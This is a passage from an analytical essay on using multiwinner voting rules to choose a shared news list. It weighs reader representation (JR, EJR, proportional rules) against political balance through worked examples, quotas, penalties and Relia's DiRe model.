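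### Readers who all seem to want the same thing

The satisfaction scores are also surprisingly high for a varied audience. On average, the STV list includes 8.94 of a reader's top ten articles. If two readers each have nine of the list's ten articles in their top tens, they must share at least eight. By the same reasoning, two readers picked at random from this study share an average of at least 7.9 of their top ten articles, out of 865.

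Few real audiences are likely to be that uniform. In the running example, no list could score above 0.60, because the two sides approve entirely different articles. In the Norwegian test, at most 10.6% of readers could have had none of their favourites on the STV list, and only if everyone else had all ten. Because these readers disagreed so little, we can learn little from the test about which rule protects minorities.

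The method used to fill in missing scores may have produced much of the agreement. If matrix factorisation gives each reader and each article only one positive number, every reader ranks the articles in the same order and every sensible rule gets a satisfaction score of 1. Using more numbers for each reader and article allows the rankings to vary more, but the paper does not report how many it used.

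Other research makes this explanation plausible. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (2023) shows that models of this type can represent only a limited number of rankings when the lists of numbers are short, and that they tend to favour popular items. *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (2023) examines principal component analysis, a related method. In the paper's mathematical model, items that only a few people like vanish from the method's output as the number of users grows, which would make readers with unusual tastes look like everybody else.

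The earlier experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues gives some idea of how much the results can change when readers' preferences are estimated differently. In its elections among readers of the same newspaper, about 45% of the stories chosen by either STV or SNTV were chosen by both. For two lists of ten, that is roughly six shared stories. In the later study, the lists shared at least eight, judging by the satisfaction scores. The two studies also used different pools of articles, which may explain some of the difference.

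### Is there a trade-off?

The test gives little evidence that reducing bias makes readers less satisfied. Across the six rules, the correlation between satisfaction and the size of the bias is 0.51, which is well within what chance could produce with six points. It falls to almost exactly zero without k-Borda, which has the least bias and the lowest satisfaction. STV has higher satisfaction and less bias than bloc voting and Chamberlin-Courant, so on these figures a platform could improve both by switching from either of them to STV.

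Even counting six points overstates the evidence, because the lists are nearly the same. The average reader's top ten contains 8.56 articles from the bloc list and 8 from the k-Borda list. Since a top ten has only ten places, those two lists must share at least seven articles, and the same calculation holds for every other pair. Any two lists therefore differ by at most three articles, and the whole range of bias scores, from −0.240 to +0.033, comes from those differences. Replacing a single football report with a story about interest rates could account for much of that range.

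The table also doesn't show that voting rules are better for readers than what newspapers already do. The study did not include an ordinary most-read list, and the closest rule it tested, bloc voting, has a satisfaction score that cannot be right. It is still clear, even without an experiment, that a rule that ignores political labels can't be expected to meet a political target, though it may do so by luck.

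### What a stronger test would need

Mondal and colleagues called for a mechanism that handles both demands at once but did not build one. Nobody appears to have repeated or extended their experiment. Gawron and Faliszewski (2022) mention it in one sentence of *Using Multiwinner Voting to Search for Movies*, which applies voting rules to film ratings. *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice* (2025) uses voting to combine several ideas of fairness, but for personalised recommendations. Relia's model comes closer to such a mechanism because it sets separate minimums for groups of candidates and groups of voters, but it is a general model of elections and has not been tried on a news list.

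Using real votes would improve the test most. A few hundred people could each rate the same 50 articles, so no ratings would be missing. Researchers could then hide some of the ratings, predict them, and check whether minorities disappear from the predictions.

They could also ask readers about their politics. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) did this in a study of American political news, asking people how far they agreed with statements on each topic. Of the 850 people who completed the survey, 595 passed its qualification questions. Such answers would make it possible to report satisfaction separately for each side. The 10/0 list in the running example would then score 1 for left-leaning readers and 0 for right-leaning ones, a difference that can't be seen from the average of 0.60. In their work on comments about campus protests,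 Revel and colleagues used another useful measure, which was how many users approved of at least one of the selected comments.

People from both sides should label the articles, with "not political" as an option, so that football reports are not counted. The test would also need many elections instead of one, and an ordinary most-read list and a random list for comparison. A daily election in February and March 2017, as in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, would give 59 lists per rule and show how much the scores vary from day to day.

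Researchers could vary one setting, p, instead of comparing six unrelated rules. The rules that Gawron and Faliszewski use give a list 1 point for the first item on it that a person likes, 1/2ᵖ for the second, 1/3ᵖ for the third and so on. Setting p to 0 selects the most-approved items, and setting it to 1 gives proportional approval voting. As p grows, the rule approaches the approval version of Chamberlin-Courant. Raising p step by step would show whether political balance changes as representation spreads to more readers.

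The Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet has released newer data on what its readers clicked on between 27 April and 8 June 2023. It chose those weeks to avoid events such as elections, when political balance matters most. It also included only people with at least five clicks in a three-week period, which leaves out the least active readers.

A much easier check is possible with the original study. Mondal and colleagues published sample result files with their code, and the satisfaction scores imply that the six lists contain at most 21 different articles in total. If the files match the published table, someone who reads Norwegian could go through the articles and count those about politics.

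## Why representation and balance can conflict

The Norwegian test could not show whether a list that represents its readers has to be unbalanced, but simple arithmetic can show when it does. People often confuse three aims for a shared list: the highest total approval, representation of readers, and a balanced mix of content. Total approval depends on how many approvals the articles receive, representation depends on which readers give them, and balance depends only on the articles' labels.

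One list can meet all three aims if all readers approve the same ten articles, of which five lean left and five lean right. The aims can conflict when readers' tastes differ. Suppose a site has 80 left-leaning readers, who all approve the same ten left-leaning articles and no others, and 20 right-leaning readers, who all approve the same ten right-leaning articles and no others. Each left-leaning article on the list adds 80 approvals, and each right-leaning one adds 20.

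| Left/right articles | Total approval | Price (800 ÷ total) | Satisfies JR | Satisfies EJR | Meets a 5/5 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/0 | 800 | 1.00 | No | No | No |
| 9/1 | 740 | 1.08 | Yes | No | No |
| 8/2 | 680 | 1.18 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5/5 | 500 | 1.60 | Yes | No | Yes |

JR rules out only lists that leave ten readers who share an approved article with nothing they approve of, so it permits any split from 9/1 to 1/9. EJR also accounts for a group's size, and guarantees eight slots to the 80 readers and two to the 20. Proportionality for solid coalitions does the same if the readers on each side rank their side's ten articles first. All ten slots are then taken, so a platform that offers either of these stronger guarantees cannot also promise a 5/5 split, but one that offers only JR can.

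Splitting the list equally also loses more approvals as the audience becomes more lopsided. If the majority makes up a share p of the readers, the list with the most approvals gets 2p times as many as a 5/5 list. That is 1.2 times as many for the 60/40 audience and 1.6 times as many for this 80/20 audience.

### How close the target has to be to the audience

If the platform aims for 8/2 instead, one list satisfies both EJR and the target, although it still gets 120 fewer approvals than the 10/0 list. The survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) notes that a target can come from the voters' preferences or from outside. In its example of outside quotas, each candidate in an election has a party and a home region. The committees that win without the quotas violate them, so imposing the quotas changes who is elected.

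The target does not have to match the audience exactly. With 59 left-leaning readers and 41 right-leaning ones, EJR guarantees five slots to the left and four to the right, and the platform can give the tenth to either side. A 5/5 list is therefore possible until the majority reaches 60. With the lower quota of just over n/(k + 1), proportionality for solid coalitions is stricter and rules out a 5/5 list once the majority reaches 55.

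Readers with mixed tastes leave much more room for balance. Suppose 21 of the 80 left-leaning readers also approve the ten right-leaning articles. The other 59 can claim only five slots. Any group that includes one of the 21 has a member who approves all ten articles on a 5/5 list, which is enough for EJR. The 5/5 list now satisfies EJR, even though the site's audience is as left-leaning as before. This is partly because EJR is lenient and depends only on the best-served member of each group.

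A platform can also strengthen JR without tying slots to a group's size. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) studies one such version, called semi-strong JR. Whenever at least n/k readers approve the same article, each of them must approve at least one article on the list, whereas JR requires this of only one of them. In the 80/20 example, every list from 9/1 to 1/9 also passes this test. But some elections have no list that satisfies it. In one of the paper's examples, four articles each have enough support to require representation, but the list has only three slots.

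Another option is to require only as much representation as a balanced list allows. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026) presents a framework that can include outside requirements, such as gender balance on a committee. If a news platform took this approach with a 5/5 target, the 80 readers would have no claim to a sixth left-leaning article, but groups among them could still have claims about which five left-leaning articles to show.

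A target based on the audience should avoid the conflict, but may not if the platform measures the audience by reading time, as Mondal and colleagues do. If each of the 20 right-leaning readers reads four times as long as each left-leaning reader, the target is 5/5, which conflicts with proportional representation as an outside target would.

A proportional voting rule may miss even an accurate target if one side's tastes are more uniform. In *Beyond Lower Quota*, Baychkov, Lackner and colleagues (2026) simulated elections with ten winners and two groups of 50 voters. Ten candidates were close to the first group's views and 90 were close to the second's, and each voter approved the ten nearest. Everyone in the first group therefore approved the same ten, while the second group's approvals were scattered. Proportional approval voting gave the second group an average of only 3.5 winners, though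 that group had half the voters.

EJR does not require this result, since it guarantees the first group only five slots and the rule gave it 6.5. A related rule, Sainte-Laguë approval voting, counts a voter's successive approved winners as 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on. It gave the second group 4.9 slots, but it does not always satisfy EJR. A similar imbalance could occur on a news site with an evenly divided audience if readers on one side all like the same few stories and readers on the other side have more varied tastes. The list would then lean towards the more uniform side, and an outsider might mistake this for editorial bias.

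### An article's leaning is not its readership

The examples so far assume that readers like only articles that share their political leaning, which is not always true of real articles. For the earlier audience of 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning readers, the pool might also include ten articles that break this pattern. Five are columns in which conservatives endorse the left's candidate. They are labeled right-leaning, but only the 60 left-leaning readers approve them. The other five are investigations by left-leaning newspapers into left-wing politicians. They are labeled left-leaning, but only the 40 right-leaning readers approve them.

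| Articles on the list | Labels, left/right | Liked by each left-leaning reader | Liked by each right-leaning reader | Total approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ordinary left, 5 endorsements | 5/5 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| 6 ordinary left, 4 investigations | 10/0 | 6 | 4 | 520 |
| 5 ordinary left, 1 endorsement, 4 ordinary right | 5/5 | 6 | 4 | 520 |

Like the earlier list with columns by conservatives attacking their own party, the list with five endorsements has balanced labels but nothing for right-leaning readers. It also has the highest possible total approval. The list with four investigations represents both sides in proportion, but all ten of its labels are left-leaning.

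The remaining list is balanced by its labels and also represents both sides in proportion. Ordinary articles alone could not do both, because EJR guarantees six slots to the 60 readers. The one endorsement counts towards the right's share of labels and the left's share of readers. A platform can use such articles to meet both requirements formally. For the 80/20 audience, it could show five ordinary left-leaning articles, three endorsements and two ordinary right-leaning articles. That list is 5/5 by labels and 8/2 by readers. Right-leaning readers would still like only two of the articles, and they might reasonably feel that the other three with right-leaning labels were included only to make the list look balanced.

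Relia illustrates the same distinction with a small election for two seats. Two men and two women run, and three voters from California and one from Illinois rank them. Each ranking gives a candidate between 0 and 3 points. The highest-scoring pair has 17 points and includes at least one of the two candidates each state would have chosen by itself, but both members are men. The best pair with one man and one woman has 13 points but includes neither of Illinois's choices. The best pair that meets both requirements has 12. Requiring representation of both states loses no points here and requiring gender balance loses four, but requiring both loses five. Adding up the separate losses can therefore underestimate the loss from requiring both.

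### What representation costs in total approval

Requiring representation can reduce total approvals even if the platform has no balance target. In the 60/40 example, the best list that satisfies JR is 9/1, with 580 approvals instead of the maximum 600, so the price of JR is 600 ÷ 580, or about 1.03. The price of EJR is 600 ÷ 520, or about 1.15. With two separate camps and ten slots, the price of JR is at most about 1.10, when the majority has 90 of the 100 readers.

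JR can reduce total approvals by a larger factor when many small groups each want something different. Suppose 30 readers approve the same ten articles, and the other 70 form seven groups of ten, each of which approves only one article of its own. A list of the ten popular articles gets 10 × 30 = 300 approvals. JR requires an article for each of the seven small groups, which leaves three slots for popular ones. The total falls to 7 × 10 + 3 × 30 = 160, so the list without JR gets 1.875 times as many approvals.

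Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Justified Representation*, show that this type of example is close to the worst case, and that the worst price is about √k/2 for long lists. The square root comes from a balance between two effects. Let the large group have s times n/k readers, and let the rest form k − s groups of n/k readers, each with one article of its own. Counting approvals in units of n/k, the popular articles get sk approvals, while the best list that satisfies JR gets s² + (k − s). Then

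price = sk ÷ (s² + k − s) = k ÷ (s + k/s − 1).

The loss of support is small when s is large, because few small groups remain to claim slots, and also when s is small, because the articles those groups displace had little support anyway. The loss is greatest when s = √k, where support falls by a factor of k ÷ (2√k − 1), or roughly √k/2. For a list of 100 items, support could therefore fall by a factor of about five, but most news lists are much shorter.

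A large drop in approvals does not necessarily count against JR. In the example where JR reduces total approvals from 300 to 160, a ratio of 1.875, the first list has nothing for 70 of the 100 readers, while the second has something for everyone. The 30 like-minded readers still get three articles they like, down from ten.

A stronger guarantee need not reduce total approval more in the worst case. In *Completing Priceable Committees*, Brill and Peters (2023) prove that some list satisfying EJR+, a guarantee even stronger than EJR, always keeps at least 2/√k − 1/k of the highest possible total approval. For ten slots that is 53%, so the highest possible total is at most 1.88 times that list's total. The example with 30 like-minded readers nearly reaches this ratio. Its list already gives those readers their proportional share of three articles, so moving from JR to EJR loses no approval there.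 With two camps, the move does lower total approval, as the 60/40 example shows.

These losses apply to the best list that satisfies a guarantee, and a platform could choose a much worse list that also satisfies it. If no ten readers approve the same article, even a list of articles that nobody likes satisfies JR. A platform should therefore treat JR as a minimum and still try to choose popular articles.

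In simulations, requiring JR reduced total approval by far less on average than in the worst case. Elkind and colleagues generated 100 elections from each of three models, with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten winners. They set each voter's average number of approvals to ten, because earlier work had found JR especially hard to satisfy at that level. When voters approved candidates at random, requiring JR did not reduce total approval. When voters and candidates were scattered along a line and voters approved those nearby, it reduced total approval by about 4%. When they were scattered over a square instead, the reduction was about 1.5%.

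Lists that gave the largest possible number of voters at least one approved winner lost much more total approval: 12% in the random model, 21.5% on the line and 25% on the square. None of the three models divides voters into political camps, so the figures may not apply to a polarised site. But the loss from JR in the two-camp examples is similarly modest, at 3.3% for the 60/40 audience and 7.5% for the 80/20 one.

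### When some articles are better than others

Total approval is the same for a careful investigation and a careless rumour if the same number of readers like them. Boehmer, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities*, give each candidate a quality score of up to 1, which does not depend on the votes. For news, the score might measure reliability. They then ask how much total quality a list must lose to represent voters.

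Ordinary JR can sacrifice nearly all of a list's total quality. Suppose the list holds ten articles. Ten readers approve ten excellent articles with a score of 1, and each of nine other groups of ten approves a single rumour with a score of 0.05. JR requires all nine rumours, so the total quality is 1.45 instead of a possible 10. As the rumours' scores approach zero, the loss approaches a factor of k. The worst-case loss in total approval also rises to a factor of k if each approval is weighted by the article's quality.

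Boehmer and colleagues propose "reciprocal" guarantees, under which a group needs more members to claim a slot for a weaker article. With 100 readers and ten slots, ten readers can claim a slot for an article scoring 1, but an article scoring 0.5 needs 20 readers and one scoring 0.05 needs 200. At most five articles scoring 0.5 can then claim slots. If the platform fills the other five slots with articles scoring 1, the total score is 7.5 out of a possible 10. Boehmer and colleagues prove that this is the worst case, so there is always a list that satisfies the guarantees and keeps at least three-quarters of the highest possible total score.

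This approach is risky for political balance because whoever sets the scores also decides how many slots each side can claim. Suppose the 80 readers' articles all score 1. If the 20 right-leaning readers' articles score 0.5, those readers can claim one slot instead of two, and at 0.4 they can claim none. The lower scores might be justified if those articles were unreliable.

Quality scores can also strengthen a minority's claims. An editor could satisfy JR by giving right-leaning readers the lowest-quality article they are willing to read. Boehmer and colleagues' "threshold" version of JR prevents this. If ten readers all approve an article, the list must include an article at least as good that at least one of them approves.

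### Does a 5/5 list wrong the majority?

If a list of eight left-leaning and two right-leaning articles is replaced with five of each, each of the 80 left-leaning readers sees three fewer articles they approve of, and each of the 20 right-leaning readers sees three more. In total, the majority loses 240 approvals and the minority gains 60. The balanced list has one slot for every 16 left-leaning readers and one for every four right-leaning readers, which is hard to reconcile with Chakraborty and colleagues' principle that every user should have an equal voice.

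Baychkov and colleagues argue that overrepresenting a group can be as serious a fault as underrepresenting it. They define a group's upper quota as its proportional share, rounded up. The upper quota of the 20 readers is two, but a 5/5 list gives them five. With two sides and a full list, overrepresenting one always means underrepresenting the other. If there are many small groups instead, the loss can be spread so that no group large enough to claim a slot loses one, and the list may then still satisfy a guarantee like EJR.

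However, counting approvals probably exaggerates what the majority loses. If nobody has time for more than five articles, the 8/2 list provides 80 × 5 + 20 × 2 = 440 useful approvals, the 5/5 list provides 500, and the 10/0 list provides only 400, despite having the highest total approval. With the 5/5 list, left-leaning readers would have less choice but still as much as they could read. A platform could check whether the five-article limit is realistic by counting how many articles people usually open from the list.

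Unlike a parliament, a news list also does not bind anyone. Readers can easily skip an article, and they may benefit from seeing what other people are reading. This is one reason to give opposing views equal room, as in the deliberative model of democracy that Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe. Their critical model goes further and reverses the existing proportions, so if 80% of opinion in a society leaned left, the list would have two left-leaning articles and eight right-leaning ones. That list also satisfies JR, although it gets only 320 approvals from the 80/20 audience. As a target moves further in this direction, a platform can rely less on its own readers' wishes to defend it and must rely more on a view about what the public ought to see.

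### Does a proportional list wrong the minority?

Two articles out of ten may seem fair to a group with 20% of the readers, but the group can lose both articles on a small screen. If the list has only four slots, a group needs 25 of the 100 readers to claim one. The 20 right-leaning readers then have no claim under JR, EJR or any other guarantee based on n/k, and the platform could leave them out every day. Fairness over a week would give them roughly one slot in five, but a rule that treats each day as a separate election does not take earlier days into account.

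Chingoma and colleagues question the proportional standard. They argue that a larger group should not get more items when the aim is to show the diversity of opinion, and that JR is the only established guarantee that fits this aim. An inclusive selection shows more people that their input counts, which may encourage them to take part again. It also gives a fuller picture of what a population thinks and may help a group reach better decisions.

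This argument suits a list of opinions better than a list of news. Repeating a view adds little to a summary of a public debate, but ten reports that appeal to left-leaning readers can cover ten different events. If the platform gives each group the same number of slots regardless of size, a faction can also gain slots by splitting in two.

Proportional guarantees can also work against people who do not belong to any large group. Suppose a list has ten slots, 50 readers approve the same five articles, and another 50 form ten groups of five, with each group approving a different article. EJR requires the list to include all five of the first group's articles. The other five slots can satisfy only 25 of the remaining readers, which leaves 25 with no article they approve. A list with one popular article and nine of the others would leave out only five people. Even JR guarantees nothing to groups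 of five because they are too small, so a platform that wants to include them has to aim directly at reaching as many readers as possible.

The majority's complaint is strongest when the list is presented as a record of what readers chose. A box labelled "most read" that always showed five articles from each side would be misleading, even if it had civic benefits. Editors have more freedom to depart from the audience's preferences in a list labelled "top stories". The minority has its strongest complaint when the list contains nothing for it. On the 80/20 site, including a single article for the minority would fix that and lose only 60 of 800 approvals. It is harder to argue that fairness between readers entitles 20 people to half the list. A platform that wants a 5/5 split for such an audience needs another reason, such as a duty to inform the public about both sides.

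## Building balance into the selection

Once a platform has chosen a target, it needs a procedure for selecting each day's articles to meet it. In the running example of 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning readers, choosing the articles with the most approvals produces a list of ten left-leaning articles and no right-leaning ones. The platform can correct this by limiting the number of articles from each leaning, subtracting points for imbalance, reserving slots for groups of readers, or balancing across several lists.

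### Political quotas

A political quota sets a minimum or maximum number of articles for each leaning. Suppose a platform requires at least four left-leaning and four right-leaning articles in a list of ten. It adds articles from most to least approved, skipping any that would leave too few slots to meet the minimums. After six left-leaning articles, a seventh would leave only three slots for the right, so the platform fills the last four with right-leaning articles. This list has 520 approvals in total. Raising the minimum to five produces a list with five articles of each leaning and 500 approvals.

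*Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) proves that this procedure always finds the highest-scoring list the quotas allow, provided that each article has its own score and only one leaning. It also proves that the best list with an exact half-and-half split always has at least half of the highest possible score. For example, if lists are scored by total approvals and the ten most-approved articles all lean left, the platform can keep the top five, which have at least half of the ten articles' approvals.

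The usual loss may be much smaller. *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2018) mentions the political leaning of news items as one use for quotas, and tests quotas in 1,000 simulated elections with 12 winners. The simulations scatter 400 voters and 120 candidates over a square and treat its four quarters as groups. Each quarter has the same number of voters, but one has a third of the candidates and another only a sixth. Quotas that match the voters' shares keep 91.6% of the best score under bloc voting, 97% under SNTV, 98.9% under k-Borda and all of it under Chamberlin-Courant. But many of these voters are near a border and would be happy with a winner from the next quarter. The running example has two separate camps, and a 5/5 list there keeps only 83% of the best score.

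A quota guarantees only the mix of labels. Suppose the pool again includes the five columns in which conservatives endorse the left's candidate. Each has 60 approvals, while an ordinary right-leaning article has 40, so a platform that fills a 5/5 quota with the most-approved articles will give the right's slots to those five columns. The list then meets the quota but contains nothing the other 40 readers approve of.

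Labelling errors get onto the list in the same way, and they may not cancel out even when each side has the same number. Suppose two of the ten left-leaning articles are mislabelled as right-leaning, and two of the right-leaning articles are mislabelled as left-leaning. The two most-approved articles with a right-leaning label are the mislabelled ones. The platform picks both and adds three that really are right-leaning, so a list with five articles under each label actually contains seven left-leaning articles and three right-leaning ones.

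Research on elections mostly uses hard limits of this kind to enforce diversity, according to *Maximizing Index Diversity in Committee Elections* (2026). The paper also describes a study of a Swiss primary election in which voters first chose the limits and then elected candidates within them. A news site could also let its readers set the balance target, although the 60 left-leaning readers might vote against having one.

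### Several labels at once

A platform may want to balance topics or regions as well as politics, and then taking the most-approved article at each step can miss the valid list with the most approvals. Suppose a list has two slots and needs one article of each leaning, one of them domestic and the other foreign. The candidates are a left-leaning domestic article with 60 approvals, a right-leaning domestic one with 55, a left-leaning foreign one with 50 and a right-leaning foreign one with 10. The procedure takes the left-leaning domestic article first and then has to take the right-leaning foreign one, for a total of 70 approvals. The right-leaning domestic article and the left-leaning foreign one would also meet both requirements, with a total of 105.

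Bredereck and colleagues give a slower method that finds the best list when there are two independent sets of labels. With three sets, even checking whether any list meets all the quotas is NP-hard. Celis and colleagues found the same when articles can belong to three groups.

This matters less for news, because the proofs rely on the number of labels growing with the size of the problem. A site with two leanings, five topics and two kinds of publisher has only 20 kinds of article. The site should always take the most-approved articles of each kind, so it only has to decide how many of each kind to show. There are about 20 million ways to divide ten slots among 20 kinds, and a computer can check them all quickly.

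Overlapping quotas can also rule out every good list. In an example from Celis and colleagues, 200 voters choose two winners from 50 candidates. All the voters have the same two favourites and rank the same two candidates last. Four overlapping quotas allow only these two pairs. A fifth quota, which requires at least one of the two lowest-ranked candidates, leaves only the worst pair, and the best possible score drops from 9,800 to 200. A platform that adds quotas one at a time should check how each one changes the list before making it permanent.

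Rules that score the list as a whole are harder to combine with quotas. Finding the best Chamberlin-Courant list is NP-hard even without quotas. Bredereck and colleagues show that if each article has one leaning, repeatedly adding the permitted article that raises the score most achieves at least half of the best possible score. For a list with five articles from each side, they show that adding articles in pairs, one from each side, raises this guarantee to 63%, the same as without quotas.

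Selecting articles may be easier when readers are divided only by politics. *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences* (2026) gives a fast exact method for a family of rules that includes proportional approval voting and the approval version of Chamberlin-Courant, though it does not include political quotas. The method works if readers can be ordered so that each article appeals to a consecutive group of them. Ordering readers from left to right might roughly achieve this for articles about politics, but football fans would be scattered along the line.

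### Penalties for imbalance

A quota treats one list as acceptable and the next as forbidden, however good the articles are. A penalty instead lets the platform trade balance against approvals. If L and R are the numbers of left- and right-leaning articles, the simplest version picks the list with the highest value of

total approval − λ|L − R|,

where λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. Another version squares the gap:

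total approval − μ(L − R)².

| Left/right articles | Total approval | Minus 8 × gap | Minus 12 × gap | Minus 2.5 × gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/0 | 600 | **520** | 480 | 350 |
| 9/1 | 580 | 516 | 484 | 420 |
| 8/2 | 560 | 512 | 488 | 470 |
| 7/3 | 540 | 508 | 492 | 500 |
| 6/4 | 520 | 504 | 496 | **510** |
| 5/5 | 500 | 500 | **500** | 500 |

With the simple penalty, a small change in λ can move the list from one extreme to the other. Starting from 5/5, each extra left-leaning article adds 20 approvals and widens the gap by two, which increases the penalty by 2λ. The highest-scoring list is therefore 10/0 if λ is below 10 and 5/5 if λ is above 10. At exactly 10, all six lists in the table score 500.

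With the squared penalty, each step away from an even split adds more to the penalty than the one before. When μ is 2.5, moving from 5/5 to 6/4 adds 10 points to the penalty and gains 20, but moving on to 7/3 adds another 30 to the penalty and again gains 20. The best list is therefore 6/4, as it is for any μ between about 1.7 and 5.

The value 2.5 has a further property. If a share p of the n readers approves the left-leaning articles and the rest approve the right-leaning ones, each swap towards the left adds n(2p − 1) approvals. Setting this equal to the rate at which the penalty grows gives

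L − R = n(2p − 1) ÷ 4μ.

A proportional list requires L − R = k(2p − 1), so μ must be n ÷ 4k, which is 2.5 for 100 readers and ten slots. The same μ gives 8/2 for the 80/20 audience, though other splits may require rounding. This assumes that readers approve every article on their own side. If left-leaning readers had more varied tastes and each approved only half of the left-leaning articles, those articles would have 30 approvals each, and the best list would be 5/5 or 4/6, even though left-leaning readers would still be 60% of the audience.

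Penalties are better than quotas at keeping out weak articles. Suppose that on a slow day only two right-leaning articles have 40 approvals each and the other right-leaning articles have five each. A 5/5 quota requires three of the weak ones. With a simple penalty and λ at 15, replacing a left-leaning article with a right-leaning one reduces the penalty by 30 points, so the right-leaning article needs more than 30 approvals to be worth including. The platform then shows an 8/2 list. But a penalty does not guarantee any particular split, and outsiders can check it only if they know λ and every article's approvals. The platform also has to adjust λ as its audience grows, because twice as many readers produce twice as many approvals.

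### Quotas for articles and readers together

Relia's DiRe model, short for "diverse and representative", adds quotas for groups of voters to quotas for kinds of candidate. It first computes the list each group would elect by itself, then searches for the highest-scoring list that has enough candidates of each kind and enough from each group's own list.

In the small example election, three voters from California rank the candidates 1, 2, 3, 4, and one voter from Illinois ranks them 4, 2, 3, 1. Candidates 1 to 4 get 9, 8, 4 and 3 points, in that order. Candidates 1 and 2 are men, and 3 and 4 are women. The Californians alone would elect 1 and 2, and the Illinois voter alone would elect 4 and 2.

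| Pair | Points | One man and one woman | One of California's choices | One of Illinois's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 17 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 and 4 | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 4 | 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | No | No | Yes |

Relia gives candidates 2 and 3 as the winning pair, but 1 and 4 also meet every requirement and have the same score. The choice matters to the voters because 1 and 4 give everyone their first choice, while 2 and 3 give everyone their second and third.

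On a news site, the labels would be political leanings and the groups would be left- and right-leaning readers. A platform could require five articles of each leaning and at least four from the right-leaning readers' own top ten. The second requirement rules out a list that fills the right's slots with endorsements of the left's candidate. To apply it, the platform has to know or guess its readers' politics. The method also protects only the groups the platform has defined, so it wouldn't protect theatre lovers unless the platform made them a group.

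Relia's search method begins by testing the requirements in pairs. Suppose a list of ten must include five right-leaning articles and six from the left-leaning readers' top ten. These add up to 11, so at least one article has to count towards both. If the pool has no such article, the method stops at once because no valid list exists. Otherwise it removes articles that cannot be on any valid list and fills the slots one by one. It starts with the requirement that has the fewest candidates for each missing place, tries the candidate that counts towards the most requirements, and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. In the small election this leads to candidates 2 and 4, a valid pair with only 11 points, so the search has to continue to find a better one.

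In 525 artificial elections with six winners, 50 candidates and 100 voters, the method failed to finish within 2,000 seconds in 18.9% of cases, while trying every list failed to finish in time in 93.7%. When the method did finish, it took nine to 12 minutes on average, depending on the voting rule, which is too slow for a list that changes every few minutes. But for total approval with two leanings and two groups of readers, a platform can use the same shortcut as before. Articles then come in only eight kinds, and there are 19,448 ways to divide ten slots among them.

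Finding the best list becomes hard when there are many groups. Relia (2022) proves in *On the Complexity of Finding a Diverse and Representative Committee* that the problem is NP-hard even when each candidate has a separate score and candidates and voters have just one attribute each, because one attribute can divide voters into any number of groups. Allowing a longer list doesn't avoid the difficulty. In the earlier paper, Relia showed that if every group must have one of its ten favourites, no fast method can guarantee a list much shorter than nine times the necessary length, on the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution.

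Relia also measured how much of the unrestricted score remained after adding requirements. With five winners from ten Eurovision songs, requiring a song from each region kept 97% of the score, requiring one in each language kept 88%, and requiring both kept 82%. With 12 winners from 81 United Nations resolutions, requiring two on each topic kept 99%, as did requiring six classed as significant votes, but no list could meet both requirements.

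These tests are weaker evidence about the model than they seem. Both United Nations requirements concern the resolutions themselves, and the Eurovision ones probably both concern the songs, so neither result shows how much the score falls when content quotas are combined with reader quotas. The artificial elections did combine them. Under k-Borda, the average score fell from 99% with one candidate attribute to 43% with two candidate attributes and one voter attribute. But Relia set the minimums at random, often much higher than a sensible platform would.

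In many of those elections, no list met every requirement, and the unmet ones disproportionately belonged to smaller groups of voters, even under rules meant to represent everyone. A platform therefore has to decide in advance which requirement can go unmet on days when they conflict. If it just keeps the list with the most approvals, the minority's requirements will usually be the ones left unmet.

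### Combining quotas with proportional voting

Another way to protect readers is to use a proportional voting rule within the quotas, which does not require knowing anyone's politics. Celis and colleagues could not say how to add quotas to rules such as STV, which choose winners in rounds. *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* (Kwacz, Papasotiropoulos and Skowron, 2026) has since shown how to add them to a different rule for rankings.

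They also show why ranking the articles proportionally and then applying the quotas isn't enough. In a news version of their example, there are ten events, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article about each, and the platform wants one article per event. Fifty-one readers rank all the left-leaning articles first, starting with event 1, and 49 rank all the right-leaning ones first in the same order. A proportional ranking lists the left-leaning article on event 1, then the right-leaning one on event 1, then the left-leaning one on event 2, and so on. If the platform works down this ranking and skips events it has already covered, it picks the left-leaning article every time, and the 49 readers get none of the articles they prefer.

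The rule that Kwacz and colleagues adapt, called Solid Coalition Refinement, considers the quotas at every step. It looks at groups of readers who rank the same articles above all others and gives each group a claim:

claim = readers in the group ÷ (articles on the list that they accept + 1).

The group with the largest claim gets the next slot, which is filled from the articles the quotas still allow. In the example, the 51 readers get the first slot, and their claim drops to 25.5. The other 49 readers get the next slot. They can no longer have the article on event 1, so they get the one on event 2. The final list is split 5/5.

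Kwacz and colleagues prove that the rule is proportional whenever the constraints form a matroid. Roughly, if removing several articles would make room for a new one, removing just one of them is enough. Limits on each leaning have this property, and so does a limit of one article per event, but the two together generally do not. For every other kind of constraint, there is some election in which the rule is not proportional. The quota also takes priority over the proportionality guarantee when the two conflict.

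*A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* offers PropRank, a rule for numerical scores instead of rankings. PropRank has a proven guarantee under the same kind of constraints. The paper recommends a setting that halves this guarantee, because that setting did better in experiments.

### The right mix at every length

A list of ten articles can have the right mix overall but not in the first four, which may be all that fit on a phone screen. Sequential Phragmén, a method from the 1890s, avoids this by building the list from the top. Every reader earns credit at the same rate, and each article costs one credit. As soon as the readers who approve of an article have one credit between them, they buy it. The article takes the next place on the list, and those readers' balances return to zero.

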